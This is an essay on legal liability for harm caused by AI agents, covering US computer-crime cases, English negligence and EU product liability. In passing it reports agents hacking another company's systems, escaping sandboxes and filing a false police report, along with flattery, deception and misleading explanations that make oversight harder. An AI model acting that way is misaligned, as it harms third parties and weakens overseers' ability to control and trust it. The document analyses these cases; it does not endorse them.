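There are good reasons to require intent in a law that can send people to prison. Without that requirement, a researcher whose program accidentally connected to the wrong computer might be a criminal. But the requirement also weakens the law's response to a serious intrusion. Seven hundred people doing what these agents did would have faced long prison sentences, while a company whose agents do it by accident is more likely to face a civil suit about its testing practices, like California's. The state will face the same problem of intent if it argues under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they broke a hacking statute. Claims that the practices were unfair and fraudulent avoid that problem.

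*Amazon v. Perplexity* applies computer-crime law to an AI agent where intent is much easier to prove. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for customers. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent was entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts even though Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A federal district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

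Perplexity built the agent to enter those accounts, and its customers asked it to do so. The difficult question was whose permission counted when the customer had agreed to the access and Amazon had refused. OpenAI did not build its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and nobody gave them permission to do so. No ruling on whose permission counts would establish the intent that is missing in a case like OpenAI's. Such a ruling matters more to companies that deliberately send agents to websites whose owners don't want them.

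### Other actions against AI developers

California's suit is one of several American attempts to hold AI developers responsible, and they concern different decisions.

| Action | Whom it targets | Decision at issue |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI | Testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and misleading the public about it |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Developing and running agents that the companies cannot reliably control |
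| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Releasing and marketing ChatGPT despite warnings |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories | None publicly singled out |

The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers much more than the Hugging Face attack. They cite reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cyberattacks and other losses of control. Their examples include a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. By suing five developers together, they avoid OpenAI's objection that it has been singled out, but they will have to show what each company did wrong. They ask only for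 a court order. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they themselves lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

Florida sued OpenAI before the July attack, over a chatbot rather than agents that hack. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put releasing products quickly ahead of users' safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. It also alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and causes behavioural addiction. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims, and reports that the state seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

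The allegation of addiction resembles combined harm. A filter might correctly judge each of a thousand friendly replies harmless, even though together they could make a teenager dependent on the chatbot. Florida's case therefore also requires judging the whole product and the decision to release it. Florida goes further than California by trying to hold Altman personally liable, which will require evidence of what he knew and decided.

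The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is conducting a broader inquiry, which an official confirmed to Reuters in September. It could establish whether other laboratories had the same weaknesses as OpenAI and knew about them, though an inquiry doesn't accuse anybody. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

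California and the nonprofits mainly want to change how companies develop their models. Neither suit is designed to compensate a business for the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing its systems. To recover those costs, a business would normally have to bring its own claim and prove its loss.

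## One harm under English negligence and European product liability

An injured patient who sues over an AI agent in English negligence law would have to show that somebody was careless, whereas under the European Union's new product liability rules she would have to show that a product was defective.

Suppose a software company, the application developer, sells an agent that orders medicines for clinics. It built the agent on a general-purpose AI model from another company, the model developer. A healthcare group uses the agent in 100 clinics and lets it order up to 20 doses of an antibiotic at a time, with a check that compares each order with that limit. One weekend the agent reads an inaccurate report of a coming shortage and places 400 orders of 20 doses, four for each clinic. The check approves them all. The region's only warehouse holds 7,500 doses, so it runs out after 375 orders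 and the other 25 have to wait. On Monday a hospital outside the group can't get the drug for a patient with a severe infection. She receives a less effective substitute and permanently loses her hearing.

Nobody attacked the agent or told it to stockpile. The patient has no contract with any of the three companies, so in England she would probably sue in negligence.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

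Very few claims about harm from AI have reached the English courts. The fullest guide to how judges might decide them is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts. The taskforce's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the country's most senior judges, but the statement is an opinion and does not bind any court. It may still be influential. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, although he advised on the new statement and so has some stake in its success.

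The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. An AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, so the claimant must find a person or company that is. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose". In the patient's case, that is the healthcare group, though the two developers also made decisions that led to the shortage.

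### Who owed the patient a duty?

The healthcare group owes a duty of care to its own patients. It is much less certain whether it owes one to a patient at another hospital, because buyers do not normally have to consider what they leave for other customers. English courts are also very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out. In the patient's favour, she suffered a physical injury, not just a financial loss, and anyone who runs clinics knows what can happen when an essential drug runs out. A court would probably have to extend the law to find a duty here, and courts do that gradually, by analogy with earlier cases.

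The taskforce's closest example for the application developer is a tool that reads medical scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The purchasing agent's developer is in a similar position. It knows that its product orders medicines, and a pharmacist who sees one order for 20 doses can't tell that there are 399 others. The analogy is imperfect because the patient is further removed from the product than someone whose scan it reads.

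The model developer is less exposed to liability. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, and its developer may never have considered drug warehouses. The taskforce considers the developer unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But according to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a duty may exist where foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. A developer that advertised its model for hospital purchasing would therefore lose much of this protection.

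The taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to penalise responsible companies. A&O Shearman replies that few companies should be tempted to withhold an update, because doing so would make an injury more likely and could itself be careless.

### Why the approvals are weak evidence of care

If there was a duty, the court would turn to the standard of care. Mandagere says it would probably ask which AI the company deployed, how the company tested it, whether the company took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether it should have used AI at all. These questions all concern decisions people made before the agent placed any orders.

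Nobody disputes that the check enforced its limit, as the 400 approvals show, but the patient complains that nothing limited the total. A weekly cap, like the running total that American brokers must keep, would have cost very little.

The application developer could reply that its product included a weekly cap, which the healthcare group had switched off. Most of the fault would then lie with the group. If the cap was instead off by default and hard to find, the reply would be much weaker.

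The claim is also weaker if the failure was hard to predict. Suppose the product had a sensible cap, but the agent avoided it by ordering the same antibiotic under several trade names, which it had never done in thorough tests. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. No programmer directly writes behaviour that results from machine learning, so the taskforce expects courts to look at the data the developer used and how the developer tested the system.

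### Autonomous acts and foreseeability

The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses this sentence under causation, where the question is whether a later event broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The patient would presumably still have to prove a duty and carelessness, even though the sentence sounds almost like strict liability. Lavy has also acknowledged a possible gap in the law when harm follows a non-negligent deployment, and there would be no such gap if developers were liable for every foreseeable autonomous act.

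The taskforce compares AI that a third person deliberately misuses to a knife, whose manufacturer is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

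The agent's own decision to stockpile is different, because no criminal chose to intervene. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares AI to a child in such cases. A child has some independence, but courts do not usually treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain of causation. On that view, the healthcare group could not avoid liability merely because the agent made the decision. California's AB 316 reaches a similar result by statute.

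Whether the act was foreseeable then depends largely on how the court describes its "kind". "Ordering medicine" was obviously foreseeable, but "placing 400 orders in a weekend because of an inaccurate report" probably was not. The best description is "ordering far more than the clinics need", because a careful designer would guard against that, whatever the cause. If judges described every act in fine detail, almost any mistake by an agent would be unforeseeable.

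The taskforce also gives weight to the agent's autonomy and to the supervision that the company exercised or should have exercised. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets this to mean that developers are more likely to be liable as their systems do more without human input. One reason is that a person who reviews an output and acts on it may take on some of the responsibility. Nobody does this when an agent works alone all weekend, and the healthcare group can hardly rely on a lack of supervision that it should have provided.

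But autonomy can also weaken a claim, because highly autonomous agents and groups of interacting agents may behave in ways nobody predicted. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability in such cases without developing the law. As with foreseeability under AB 316, this is less difficult if the court asks what the company could foresee about the whole deployment.

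### Causation

English law normally asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. By this test, no single order caused the shortage, because without it the warehouse would have supplied its 20 doses to one of the 25 orders still waiting. The lack of a cap easily meets the test, because a weekly cap of 2,000 doses would have left at least 5,500 in the warehouse. The patient would also have to prove that the antibiotic would probably have saved her hearing.

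Perhaps nobody will ever discover why the agent trusted the report. That doesn't matter if the carelessness was failing to set a cap, since a cap would have stopped the orders whatever the agent's reasons. If the patient blamed poor training instead, she would have to show that a better-trained agent would have acted differently, which is far harder. Experts might test this by running simulations with different inputs or guardrails. If a company failed to keep records that it should have kept and that would have answered the question, courts may judge the claimant's evidence more generously.

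The usual test can fail when several companies are at fault. Suppose three healthcare groups had each carelessly ordered 4,000 doses. Any two of the orders would have emptied the warehouse, so each group could truthfully say that the patient would have gone without the drug anyway. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the final statement added a discussion of "material contribution", a principle for cases in which no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm. Under this principle, proving that each group materially contributed to the harm may be enough. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI. Mandagere stresses that the principle requires more than one wrongdoer, so it might not help a patient who could prove carelessness against only one group.

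### When everybody was careful

If all three companies took reasonable care, the patient would probably get nothing from them. In the taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Vicarious liability would not help her, because an agent is not a person who can commit a legal wrong.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it probably doesn't cover an agent that is purely software. It might cover an ordering cabinet with the same software built in. That difference is hard to justify when both could empty the warehouse. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act. In July, Clyde & Co said in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that it expected a consultation later in the year.

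The patient's position might be better if her own hospital had used the agent. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to its patients, which means it can't escape liability by passing the work to somebody else. The taskforce gives the example of a health service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to try to recover the money from the developer. The patient could argue that obtaining her antibiotic was as much part of her treatment as diagnosing the infection, though this would go beyond the taskforce's example.

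### The European directive

If the same events took place in an EU country, the patient would need to prove only her injury, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them, because the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable to injured people.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. Member states have until the same date to put the new rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. One private party normally cannot sue another directly under a directive, so in a state that missed the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the directive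 as far as they can.

Under the directive, software is a product even if the customer only uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, which clearly includes the application developer. The model is a component of the agent, so the model developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective. The patient could claim the full amount from either developer. The model developer would have a defence if it proved that the defect came from the design of the agent, as the missing cap did. That defence would be harder to establish if the problem was that its model relied too heavily on unreliable reports.

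The healthcare group only used the agent, so it is normally outside the directive. It would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use, or had substantially modified it and then put it into service. Adjusting the order limit within a range the developer planned for would not be enough. The patient would have to sue the group under national law, which usually requires fault.

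The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims. It would have covered damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*. The EU has since scrapped the proposal, as Ashurst's *Digital Economy Soundbite* reported in February 2026. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend heavily on which country's law applies.

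### Can a product be defective if every order was approved?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what this patient or the healthcare group expected. It takes account of the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside it. This last factor matters if several clinics' agents buy from the same warehouse and each would be harmless on its own.

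The check's approval of all 400 orders is therefore a weak defence for the application developer. The court assesses the whole product, and the limit on each order is part of the design that the patient says was unsafe. Warning that the agent might order too much would not be a sufficient defence either, because a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe simply by listing its dangers. If another company had sold the check separately as a safety product, that company might also be liable, since courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to prevent it.

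The approvals might help the developer on one narrow point, the presumption of defect. Courts presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use. The developer could argue that the agent did not obviously malfunction because it obeyed every limit. The patient would then need another way to prove the defect.

A better defence is that the public doesn't expect purchasing software to protect a whole region's supplies, because that is the warehouse's job. This would be persuasive if the agent had bought up all the office paper, but it is much less persuasive for a product designed to buy essential medicines. If the product was defective, the warehouse's failure to ration its stock would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer might recover some of the money from the warehouse under national law.

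Strict liability still doesn't require a product to be harmless. An agent with a well-chosen cap might contribute to a serious shortage once in many years, and a court could find that it was as safe as the public is entitled to expect and reject the patient's claim. To judge that defence, the court would need the rate of shortages per run or per year, not per order.

### Learning, proof and undiscoverable defects

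Suppose no false report had misled the agent, but it had learned from the clinics' habits to order heavily before public holidays. Under the directive, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. An English negligence claim, by contrast, could fail if that kind of behaviour was unforeseeable.

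Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if these are within their control. An application developer that updates its agent every month will rarely be able to use this defence.

Once the patient had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the agent's orders and its tests. The court must presume a defect if the developer doesn't disclose this evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules intended to prevent that kind of damage. These rules may include a duty to keep logs. If the technology still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that one was likely, and she doesn't have to explain how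 the AI works. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The patient can claim for her deafness and the resulting loss of income, and national law decides whether she also gets compensation for pain. Her hospital can't claim for the cost of finding another antibiotic, and Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of investigating OpenAI's agents. A leak of private data, discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough on its own. Many of the harms that agents seem most likely to cause therefore fall outside the directive.

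The developer can also argue that the defect could not have been discovered. It must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the product was in its control would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the developer itself knew. This standard is stricter than that of the reasonable programmer, and if the developer keeps control of the software, the period may last for years after release. The defence cannot succeed for the missing cap, because multiplying 20 by 400 was enough to reveal the problem.

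The defence covers only defects that could not have been discovered. Researchers already know that AI models sometimes lose track of instructions during long tasks, so a developer can't call that weakness undiscoverable merely because nobody has a reliable remedy. The defence might succeed if agents from different companies began to influence one another's orders in a way that no known test could reveal. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest.

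The table gives the likely results if the facts were different.

| Change to the facts | English negligence | EU claim against the application developer |
|---|---|---|
| The application developer knew that orders could repeat and left out a cap | Good claim, if the court finds a duty | Strong claim |
| The agent learned to stockpile, which only the most advanced tests would have revealed | Probably fails | Probably succeeds |
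| No existing test could have revealed the problem | Probably fails | Fails, unless the state has removed the defence |
| The healthcare group switched off a cap that came with the product | Best claim is against the group | Depends partly on whether the developer should have expected this |
| Nobody is hurt, but the hospital pays more for another drug | Usually fails | Fails |

### Should careful developers pay?

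An essay in the American magazine Noema argues against relying on negligence in the United States, on the grounds that AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A company that does the usual training, testing and evaluation is unlikely to be liable if a criminal bypasses its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

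The scam is a case of misuse, and English law is also lenient towards developers in such cases. The taskforce is much more willing to hold developers liable for what an AI does autonomously. But the essay's main point applies to both kinds of case: when nobody in an industry has found an effective precaution, a company can follow normal practice, expect some people to be hurt and owe them no compensation.

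Advocates of strict liability think such a company should pay for the risks it creates. Suppose that, after every reasonable precaution, the purchasing agent still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £5 million of injuries. The expected harm is

£5,000,000 × 1/1,000 = £5,000 a year.

If the agent produces only £3,000 a year of benefit after its other costs, society would be better off without it. Under negligence law, a careful developer can keep the £3,000 and leave patients to bear the £5,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money on average and withdraw the agent. If the benefit were £50,000, the developer could keep selling the agent and compensate anyone it injured.

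Critics such as Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, fear that broad liability would make the rules uncertain and deprive people of useful technology. The second fear is reasonable because developers often receive only part of the benefit they create. Suppose the agent produces £20,000 of benefit a year, of which the developer keeps £3,000, and causes £5,000 of expected harm. Strict liability would make the developer lose money on the agent, even though withdrawing it would remove £20,000 of benefit to prevent £5,000 of expected harm.

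Advocates can reply that the clinics would rather pay more than lose such a valuable product. This answers much of the objection, since an extra £2,000 a year would cover the developer's expected loss. It doesn't account for benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who get treatment sooner or competitors who copy a good idea. But if those benefits are large, the government could subsidise the product, which seems fairer than leaving a patient who lost her hearing to bear the cost.

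Critics can point to uncertainty, since a general-purpose model may contribute to thousands of kinds of harm that its developer can't price in advance. A large company might survive an unexpected judgment that would bankrupt a small one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) finds negligence law uncertain too, because judges have to set the necessary level of care and the acceptable level of risk, although they are likely to know less about the technology than its developers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, therefore favours strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI.

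Strict liability would remove the argument about whether the developer took reasonable care, but judges applying the EU directive still have to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect a product to be. They may ask many of the same questions about design that they would ask in a negligence case. A rule without a defect requirement would avoid this, but it would need a clear limit on which harms count. American law has such a rule for abnormally dangerous activities. According to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), it covers unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. The rule might cover testing hundreds of agents on cyberattacks, but it is very unlikely to cover ordering antibiotics.

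Strict liability also gives a company little reason to prevent harm beyond what it could afford to pay for. If a shortage injured 1,000 patients, the application developer might go bankrupt before compensating most of them. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, and an insurer would have its own reasons to insist on a weekly cap. The EU directive allows but doesn't require states to compensate victims through special schemes when the liable company is insolvent.

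In the case of the purchasing agent, the advocates have the better argument. The application developer chose the design, can keep improving it, and can spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers, while the patient could do nothing to protect herself. The argument is weaker against the model developer, which may not know that its model is being used to buy medicines. The EU's rule deals with this fairly well, because the model developer pays only if its own component was defective.

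## Human employees and AI agents: where the comparison fails

Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each from the same branch of the Bank of New England. American banks had to report every cash transaction above that amount to the government within 15 days. None of McDonough's cheques was for more than $9,000, but he handed a teller two, three or four at once. The teller recorded each cheque as a separate item and gave him all the cash together. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

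Writing for the federal appeals court in Boston, Judge Bownes upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). The bank had argued that the rules gave no fair warning that several small cheques could add up to a reportable transaction. But the rules defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash from one person to another, so the number of cheques made no difference. The court did not have to decide how to treat several visits by a customer in one day. Two months earlier, the Treasury had settled that question with a new rule requiring a bank to add up a person's transactions over each business day if it knows they belong together. Brokers keep a similar running total, but the bank's restarts each day.

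The seriousness of each failure also depended on the others. A single wilful failure to report was then a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000. It became a felony, with a fine of up to $500,000, if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. Bownes counted all 31 failures as felonies. Another appeals court counted only failures that came after the total had reached $100,000. Under that rule, 21 of the 31 would have been felonies.

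### What the bank knew

The bank was guilty only if it had acted wilfully, which required knowing that it should report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know from their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Bownes approved it because large companies divide their work into small parts, and a company could otherwise plead innocence whenever no single employee knew all the parts.

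Besides knowledge, the jury had to find an intention to break the law. It could find this in an employee who deliberately failed to file a report, or in "flagrant organizational indifference" by the bank. For the latter, the judge told jurors to consider whether the bank had informed its staff about the law, checked that they obeyed it, and carried out its own policies. Jurors could not answer these questions by examining one withdrawal, because the questions concerned how managers ran the bank.

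A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. Yet the jury acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough, and convicted only the bank. The case is often remembered for the idea of collective knowledge, under which a company can be guilty even when no single employee knew enough. Since juries don't give reasons, nobody can say whether this one relied on that idea.

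Later courts have been wary of the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected it in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials while also working for businesses with an interest in the subject, and its contracts required it to disclose such conflicts. The trial judge had told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury awarded damages, which the court tripled and added penalties to, for a total of about $6.5 million.

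The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict because the trial judge's instruction allowed a company to be found liable for fraud merely because honest employees in different offices had failed to talk to one another. It left the breach of contract verdict in place. The court distinguished the Bank of New England case partly because guilt there still depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That reading is generous, since the jury in that case could also have convicted the bank for organisational indifference.

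The court's other, more useful reason is that the law on false claims already covers a company that deliberately avoids the truth or recklessly disregards it. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to use that structure to prove recklessness, without pretending that anyone knew.

Suppose one team at an AI company knows that agents have escaped from a sandbox, another knows that nobody watches the monitor at weekends, and a third schedules a dangerous test for a Saturday. A negligence claim needs no special doctrine, because a careful company would have put these facts together. If the claim requires actual knowledge, Bownes would combine the three teams' knowledge, while the D.C. Circuit would ask whether the company was reckless in keeping the teams apart. The D.C. Circuit's approach is fairer because it identifies something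 managers could have done differently.

Neither court had to consider information that exists only in an AI agent's records. An agent is not an employee, so the rule that a company knows what its employees know does not obviously apply. But a developer that stores its agents' logs and arranges its work so that nobody reads them looks much like a company whose structure keeps it ignorant. Knight Capital's staff similarly received 97 warning emails that they generally did not read.

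### Carrying employment law over to agents

A victim doesn't always have to show what a company knew. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if it chose and supervised the employee properly. An employer may also be at fault for its own conduct. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes two forms of this fault under American law: negligent selection, which means hiring someone without reasonable inquiry, and negligent supervision, which means failing to take reasonable care in training and monitoring employees.

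Careless selection and failure to supervise both have plausible equivalents for AI. A clinic that picks an agent without checking whether it can handle prescriptions has selected carelessly. If that agent then hands part of the work to other agents and chooses them badly, Gabison and Xian would treat this as the clinic's failure to supervise, because the clinic did not make the later choice itself.

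Kolt makes the broader case for applying economics and the law of agency to AI agents. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, who usually knows more about the work, has some discretion, and may not be loyal. The law of agency has developed rules for the same problems over centuries. Kolt finds all of these problems in AI agents but doubts that the usual remedies will work as well. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. Agency law may therefore be more useful for identifying the dangers of delegating to AI agents than for controlling them.

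A more basic obstacle in English law is that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong for which a company could be liable. This is why the deafened patient could not rely on vicarious liability. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, add that an organisation can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly. American agency law poses a similar difficulty because it requires both sides to consent to the relationship, and Gabison and Xian doubt that current agents can genuinely consent to anything.

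Because of this obstacle, a company can reduce its liability by replacing staff with agents. If a human clerk had carelessly placed the 400 orders that emptied the medicine warehouse, and owed the deafened patient a duty of care, the healthcare group would have to compensate the patient even if its managers had done nothing wrong. When an agent does the clerk's job, the patient faces the same danger but has a weaker claim, because she has to prove that the managers or a developer were careless.

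A legislature could remove that advantage by making companies liable for an agent's conduct whenever the same conduct would have been negligent in an employee. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already uses an imaginary human driver to decide whether a self-driving car has committed an infraction.

Even a law that treated AI agents as employees would have trouble with harm caused by many individually acceptable actions. A clerk who placed 400 orders in one weekend would be careless, because a person is expected to remember what they ordered an hour ago. If 400 clerks in different offices each placed one order, none of them would have done anything wrong, so a patient harmed by the combined orders would get no compensation through vicarious liability. An agent can resemble either the one clerk or the 400, depending on whether the company runs it as one long session or as 400 short sessions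 that share no memory. The patient's compensation shouldn't depend on how the company configures the software. The company fails to limit the total in both cases, and that failure is a better basis for liability than treating the agent as an employee.

### Intentions, refusal and punishment

An employee has intentions of their own, so when one steals from a customer, most people blame the thief first. An agent that did the same could not be guilty in law, but the blame would not automatically pass to its developer, because not every harm has to be someone's fault. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is no more culpable because the agent can't be. Under laws that require intent, this difference helps the developer. Suppose an agent had processed McDonough's withdrawals and recorded in its log that it skipped the report because he was a good customer. Prosecutors would have had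 no employee whose intention they could attribute to the bank, and would have had to prove organisational indifference.

Employees can also refuse. A clerk told to do something dangerous may object, ask a manager, resign or go to the authorities, and an employer gets this protection without designing it. An agent refuses only if its training and instructions lead it to, so the developer largely decides when that happens. This increases the developer's responsibility, even more so when the developer removes the refusals, as California alleges OpenAI did for its tests. If a user tricks an agent into complying, part of the responsibility shifts to the user.

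Punishment works partly by deterrence. An employer can rely on its staff to fear dismissal or prison, and a bank teller tempted to steal has reasons not to that the bank did not supply. A developer can't assume that threats affect an agent in the same way. Gabison and Xian point out that anyone correcting an agent's incentives must first understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do. Retraining can change an agent's behaviour, but this is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a person, and usually only the developer can do it thoroughly. The developer therefore has to build in much of the restraint that an employer gets from the criminal law. A deployer who can't retrain the model has fewer ways to correct it but can still stop using it.

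An employee's deliberate wrong may break the chain of causation between the employer's carelessness and the harm. Similarly, an employer is not vicariously liable for what an employee does on a frolic, which means abandoning the job for purposes of their own. Courts distinguish a frolic from a detour, in which the employee strays only a little from the job. A delivery driver who takes a longer route to buy lunch is probably on a detour, while one who drives to another city to visit a friend is probably on a frolic.

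Unlike a human employee, an agent is not a person to whom responsibility could pass. The taskforce's comparison of AI to a child and California's AB 316 both make it hard for a company to treat its agent as an independent wrongdoer. This difference rightly increases the developer's responsibility, because an agent that abandons its task has no private life to pursue. Its behaviour comes from its training, its instructions and what it encounters during the task. If it encounters an attacker's hidden instruction, the attacker can share the blame.

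### Copies, training, speed and records

In a company with 1,000 clerks, people make different mistakes and some will notice the mistakes of others, whereas 1,000 copies of one model may all have the same weakness. Having a second copy review the first copy's work helps less than adding a second clerk would, because both copies may overlook the same thing. A developer therefore owes more care before release, since one undetected flaw can do harm everywhere the model is used.

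A flaw shared by every copy of an agent matters even more after the first incident. When one copy misreads a rule, the developer has reason to suspect all of them, as Waymo had when its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, whereas an employer whose clerk misreads a rule learns mainly about that clerk. The developer can also correct every copy at once, while the employer would have to retrain its clerks one by one. A developer that leaves a known flaw in place therefore has a weaker excuse than an employer whose staff keep making the same error.

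The developer also shaped the agent, and this difference increases the developer's responsibility more than any other. An employer hires an adult whom parents, schools and earlier jobs have already shaped, and can do little more than check references. A developer chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to reward, and can test the agent before anyone uses it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that ordinary agency involves two parties, while an AI agent also has a developer, whose safeguards and standing instructions operate alongside the user's. The deployer's position is much closer to the employer's. It has to rely on the developer's test results as an employer relies on references, and if the developer has misreported them, much of the deployer's responsibility moves to the developer.

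The developer does not choose everything the agent does. Training sets tendencies, and a model may behave in ways that nobody wanted and that testing did not reveal. But a developer can test a copy of the agent in 10,000 simulated emergencies without risking anybody's safety, so it may well be to blame if it fails to, whereas an employer is seldom to blame for not testing an applicant this way.

An agent's speed makes a supervisor less to blame for failing to intervene during a run, but it makes the company more to blame for starting the run without limits. A clerk might take a day or more to type 400 orders, which gives a colleague time to notice and ask what is going on. An agent can place them before anyone has looked at the screen, and it would be unfair to blame a supervisor for not stopping a particular order in the half second before it went out. But the company knew how fast the agent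 was when it started using it, and could have limited the number of orders an hour or required a pause after the first 50.

Finally, a developer can keep every command its agent issued, replay the run and change one detail to see what happens. An employer cannot do this with its staff, and their claim to privacy at work would rule it out even if it were possible. In the Bank of New England case, the prosecution had to reconstruct what the staff knew from memos, a branch manual and a former teller's memory. An agent's records increase the developer's responsibility because they let it discover patterns that an employer would miss.

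That conclusion depends on whether the developer can read the records and whether they are reliable. When an agent works inside a hospital's own systems, privacy law or the contract may prevent the developer from reading the logs, and the duty to look then falls mainly on the hospital. Gabison and Xian list flattery, manipulation and deception among the behaviours that make oversight harder. An agent's written explanation of an action may not give the real cause, so the list of commands is usually better evidence.

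### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this in 2004. As Krook explains the argument, manufacturers are ordinarily responsible for defects in their products because they control how the products work. A machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control, so holding the manufacturer responsible seems unfair. The machine can't be responsible either. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

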